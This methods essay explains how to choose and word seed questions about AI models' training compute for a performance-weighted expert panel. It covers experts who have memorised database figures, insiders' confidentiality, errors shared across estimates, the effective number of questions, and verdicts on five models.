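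## Choosing and wording compute questions for an expert panel

Some experts will have memorized the published figures, others will know a true value from their employer, and several recorded values may share the same mistake. The analyst has to deal with these problems when choosing and wording the questions, because adjusting the score can't fix them.

### Experts who remember the database

Anyone can download Epoch AI's database for free and look up a model in seconds. *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) tells analysts to avoid anything "google-able." *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) says that experts shouldn't be able to guess the answers easily, but should know enough to form a reasonable judgment.

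Remembering compute figures is partly a sign of expertise. People who work with the figures every week will know many of them by heart, and that familiarity may also help them answer the panel's target questions. An expert who has forgotten the figure for Llama 3.1 405B can still work it out from the parameter count in the model's name and a rough memory of how much text Meta used. But someone without that expertise who studied the database the night before would do just as well on the compute questions.

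A supervised session at least prevents experts from looking up answers during it. Analysts using the Classical Model typically question experts face to face, with a facilitator present. Hemming and colleagues instead collected answers by email, using a procedure in which experts investigate each question before answering. Compute questions would be nearly useless in that format, because experts could look up the published estimates.

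The analyst can also ask for a number that nobody has published. In one of Colson's examples, the experts learn that children in a US survey averaged 90.66 on a vocabulary test, then estimate the average among first-born children. The analyst can calculate the answer from the survey data, but an expert is unlikely to have seen it. Similarly, the analyst could ask a compute panel for the median training compute of the open-weight language models in the database from a certain year.

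Asking about the median or geometric mean of many records reduces the effect of errors in individual records. If 25 records are each uncertain by a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, their geometric mean is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.25. The median is easier to explain to experts, and its error also shrinks as the number of records grows. Neither removes errors that all the records share. The answer also depends on which models Epoch AI has included, so the question has to name the database.

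### Experts who know the true value

An employee of an AI developer may know how much compute one of its models took. If the recorded value is wrong, the employee's correct answer will score badly. An honest answer could also reveal a secret, since developers usually keep these figures confidential for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes. Colson advises analysts to publish the experts' names and affiliations but not who gave which answers. That may not protect the panel's only member from Anthropic if the published answers include a very narrow range for a Claude model.

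If an expert on the panel works for a company that trained some of the models, it is better to drop that company's models for everyone. If only the employee skipped those questions, experts would answer different sets of questions and their scores would be hard to compare. Asking for the value recorded in the database would let the employee answer without revealing anything, but it would test knowledge of the database.

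If the panel has members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, excluding those companies' models would remove 21 of the 33 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The 12 that remain all have compute figures. Epoch AI grades seven of those figures High-precision, and only two of the 21 removed models have that grade. One of the seven is for Doubao-pro, whose inputs are doubtful, so the analyst would still have to read the notes.

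### Estimators who set the standard for their peers

Performance weighting checks experts against an external truth, which is why Hemming and colleagues distinguish it from methods based on self-rating or peer-rating. But an outside estimate of a closed model's compute is partly the judgment of other experts. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, for example, depends on its staff's opinion of how far Anthropic had scaled up from earlier models. If that figure were used as the answer, a panelist who disagreed with the staff's opinion would get less weight, even though nobody could say who was right.

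This matters more when the estimate required more judgment. Multiplying a published parameter count by a published token count requires very little. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people with knowledge of the field review each question. For compute questions, the reviewers could also calculate the answer separately before seeing the database. If their results differed by more than a factor of about 1.5, the answer would depend too much on who estimated it. People who produce the estimates shouldn't sit on a panel that is tested against them.

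### Answers that share an error

One mistake can make several answers wrong when the estimates behind them depend on each other. Epoch AI's estimate for Inflection-2.5, 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is based on its estimate for GPT-4, because Inflection reported only that it had used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. Inflection presumably had no access to OpenAI's logs, so the 40% figure probably relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute too.

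If the leak about GPT-4 understated its compute by half, an expert who suspected this might answer 4.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ for Inflection-2.5. Both answers could be right but would still count against the expert. The estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 also rely on comparisons that lead back to GPT-4.

Benchmark imputation creates an even larger group of related answers. Seven of the 25 compute figures on the mid-2025 list appear to come entirely from benchmark scores, and two more come partly from them. If the closed models as a group got better scores for their compute than the reference models, all seven figures would be too high.

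A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much evidence is lost. If an expert answers n questions, and the gaps between the expert's medians and the recorded values have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent questions is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective number for 10 questions | Effective number for 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
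| 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for imputed values. Suppose an expert with independent evidence gives well-calibrated ranges of a factor of 3, the records are labeled Likely, and half the variance of the records' errors comes from the shared curves. The shared part is then 0.185 out of a total variance of 0.454, a correlation of 0.41. Ten questions would contain about as much evidence as two independent ones, and ten more would add almost nothing.

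The formula is exact for the expert's average error but only approximate for the Classical Model, which counts how many answers fall in each range. If the analyst counted only the answers above the expert's median, the same errors would give an effective number of about three.

Analysts rarely know the correlation. Costa used a cruder measure for the evidence behind AI forecasts, which requires only a list of sources. He found 16 sources for 71 measurements, but 52 of the measurements came from one program at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Squaring each source's share of the measurements, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total gave an effective number of only 1.85 sources. For a panel with four imputed values, three values that depend on the GPT-4 leak and three from separate developers' reports, the same calculation is:

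1 / (0.4² + 0.3² + 3 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.6

This treats questions from the same source as exact duplicates, so it may be too pessimistic. It still shows which questions to replace. Keeping one imputed value, one value that depends on GPT-4 and eight from separate reports would restore the number to 10.

### Choosing the models

Colson recommends at least ten seed questions. They don't all need to be about compute. For a panel on AI, some could be about chips, spending or test scores.

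The analyst should start with models whose developers disclosed total training compute, then consider those with published parameter and token counts, and exclude imputed values. A High-precision grade or a Confident label isn't enough, because the figure may still depend on a guessed token count or on another model's estimate. Less famous models have an advantage if they are well documented. The training compute of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is probably harder to recall than that of Llama 3.1 405B, but an expert can estimate it in the same way.

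Hemming and colleagues also say that seed questions should have a similar format to the target questions, so a panel that will estimate quantities should be tested on quantities. Yes-or-no questions suit the Classical Model poorly because it scores ranges. Forecasters often score yes-or-no probabilities with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Hemming and colleagues note, however, that nobody had developed the Brier score into a formal weighting scheme.

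If the analyst uses yes-or-no questions, the threshold should be outside the estimate's 90% interval. For a Confident record, the threshold should differ from the estimate by at least a factor of 3, which leaves a 5% chance that the true value is on the other side. "Did GPT-4 take more than 10²⁵ FLOP?" doesn't meet this standard because 10²⁵ is inside the interval in Epoch AI's notes, which extends down to 8.2 × 10²⁴.

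Questions about the number of models above a threshold have the same weakness. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found 22 others that were probably below it but that it couldn't confidently rule out, so an expert who answered 45 might be right.

### Wording the question

Each question should make clear whether the answer is the compute the developer actually used or the entry in a particular copy of a database. Asking for the actual compute is better for well-documented models because it tests knowledge of AI. Asking for the database entry always gives the question an exact answer, but it rewards experts for predicting or remembering what the estimator wrote.

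A question about an entry in Epoch AI's database should give the file, the column and the date of the copy, and the analyst should save that copy. Epoch AI revises the database continually, and its changelog doesn't list changes to individual compute figures, so naming only the database doesn't establish which figure is the answer.

The question also needs a rule for whether to count only the final training run or to include experiments, because the choice can reverse the answer to "Which model took more compute?" Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included. It bases the latter view on OpenAI's research and development spending on compute, which it put at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

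A question about the true value could read:

> How many floating-point operations did Meta use to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B? Count only the final training run. Count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, whatever the number format. Leave out experiments, failed runs, later fine-tuning and operations repeated to save memory. Give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

If a model had undergone extensive reinforcement learning, the question writer would also have to specify whether to count the compute used for it, as well as any compute used to generate training data or train an earlier model.

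Even this wording is slightly ambiguous, because including attention raises Meta's figure by about 7%. The difference hardly matters for a factor-of-2 range, but a range of 5% around the lower figure would exclude the higher one. The analyst should choose which figure to use as the answer before seeing anyone's range. Colson also recommends testing the questions on an expert who did not help write them, which is a good way to find phrases that people read differently.

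### Revisions, disclosures and influential questions

The analyst should decide in advance what to do if an answer changes. Otherwise they would choose between the two answers after seeing which experts each one would help.

For a question about a database entry, the saved copy should determine the answer, even if the entry later changes. For a question about the true value, a developer's disclosure should replace the old answer for everyone if it follows the same counting rule and arrives before a fixed date. A new outside estimate shouldn't replace the old answer, because the difference may reflect only a change of method. If a developer discloses only an upper or lower limit, the analyst can keep the old answer if it fits the limit and drop the question if it doesn't.

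When a disclosure arrives after the deadline, the analyst can publish revised weights alongside the originals. This requires a record of what was known at each date. Costa set August 12, 2026 as the cutoff for his evidence, dated each release, revision and correction separately, and listed four systems he knew he had left out. A panel could keep a similar log for its ten or fifteen answers.

The analyst should then recalculate the weights with each question left out in turn, because one answer can change a score considerably. Hemming and colleagues scored 58 people on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The best participant's calibration score was 0.53 out of a possible 0.93, only because one more answer fell outside that person's ranges.

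With ten questions, one answer can determine whether an expert has any influence. For an expert with counts of 3, 2, 3 and 2, removing one of the three answers in the lowest range raises the calibration score from 0.014 to 0.063, which is enough to pass a cutoff of 0.05. If that answer is an outside estimate of a closed model's training compute, the expert's exclusion depends on whether the estimate was right.

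Questions that share a source should also be removed together. If three answers depend on the GPT-4 leak, removing one at a time always leaves two in the test, and the weights may look more stable than they are. If the weights still depend heavily on one question or source, the analyst can replace the questions involved or give all the experts equal weight. Hemming and colleagues found no guarantee that performance weights would improve a panel's judgments, and they consider equal weighting a legitimate outcome of the test.

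### Verdicts on five models

| Model | Available answer (FLOP) | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's report, parameters and tokens | Use |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Leak | Practice only |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ or about 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Benchmark scores, or outside estimates of chips and time | Reject |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | xAI's statements and hardware | Yes-or-no question only |
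| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | Anthropic's remark about unnamed models | Reject until Anthropic discloses a figure |

Llama 3.1 405B is the best of the five because its answer hardly depends on anyone's judgment. But the model is famous, so the session needs supervision, and the panel shouldn't include Meta employees.

GPT-4's training compute would make a poor test question because the recorded value is well known but the true value is uncertain. People who follow the field can recite 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while an expert with better information might be marked wrong. It would make a good practice question, though. Colson recommends training the experts and discussing overconfidence with them before the session, and the GPT-4 question could be used to show them how wide an honest range can be.

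GPT-4.5 is a poor choice for a question because Epoch AI's evidence supports two compute figures that differ by a factor of four. An expert who answered 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of a factor of 3, would almost exactly match one figure and miss the other. The analyst could ask whether the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but nearly every expert would say yes.

The figure for Grok-3 has a Confident label, but it depends on comparisons with other models and on statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. It is much more certain that Grok-3 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if GPT-4 took only 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, xAI's comparisons would put Grok-3 at 1.2 × 10²⁶ or more. Asking whether Grok-3 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP would be fair but easy, and would mainly identify people who haven't followed the field.

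Outsiders can know a lot about a model without knowing its training compute, as with Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists the model's results on a range of tests and ranks it 21st of 240 models on an index of capabilities. Anthropic has said only that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably among them, but a guess can't serve as the answer. The analyst could collect the experts' ranges for the model's compute now and score them if Anthropic discloses the figure before the deadline, but the panel would need a spare question in case it doesn't.

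### The cost of relying on well-documented models

These rules favor open-weight models, which are the easiest to look up and the least like the closed models that AI panels are usually asked about. An expert can estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B by multiplying two published numbers. Estimating it for a new Claude model requires judgment about Anthropic's chips, methods and priorities, and an expert who does well on the first question may do poorly on the second.

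Colson's guidance suggests a partial remedy. It ranks questions from the experts' own field above those from an adjacent one, and predictions above questions about the past. It rates a prediction from an adjacent field the same as a question about the past from their own. Hemming and colleagues also prefer predictions, and their experts forecast the results of upcoming reef surveys.

A compute panel could do the same with open-weight models. The analyst could ask for the training compute of the largest open-weight model released in the three months after the session. Nobody could look up the answer. If the developer published the token count, as most do, the analyst could calculate the compute without waiting for a database entry. Experts would have to think about developers' budgets and plans, as they would for a closed model. But the answer would also depend on luck and release dates, and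 the panel would have to wait three months to weight its experts.
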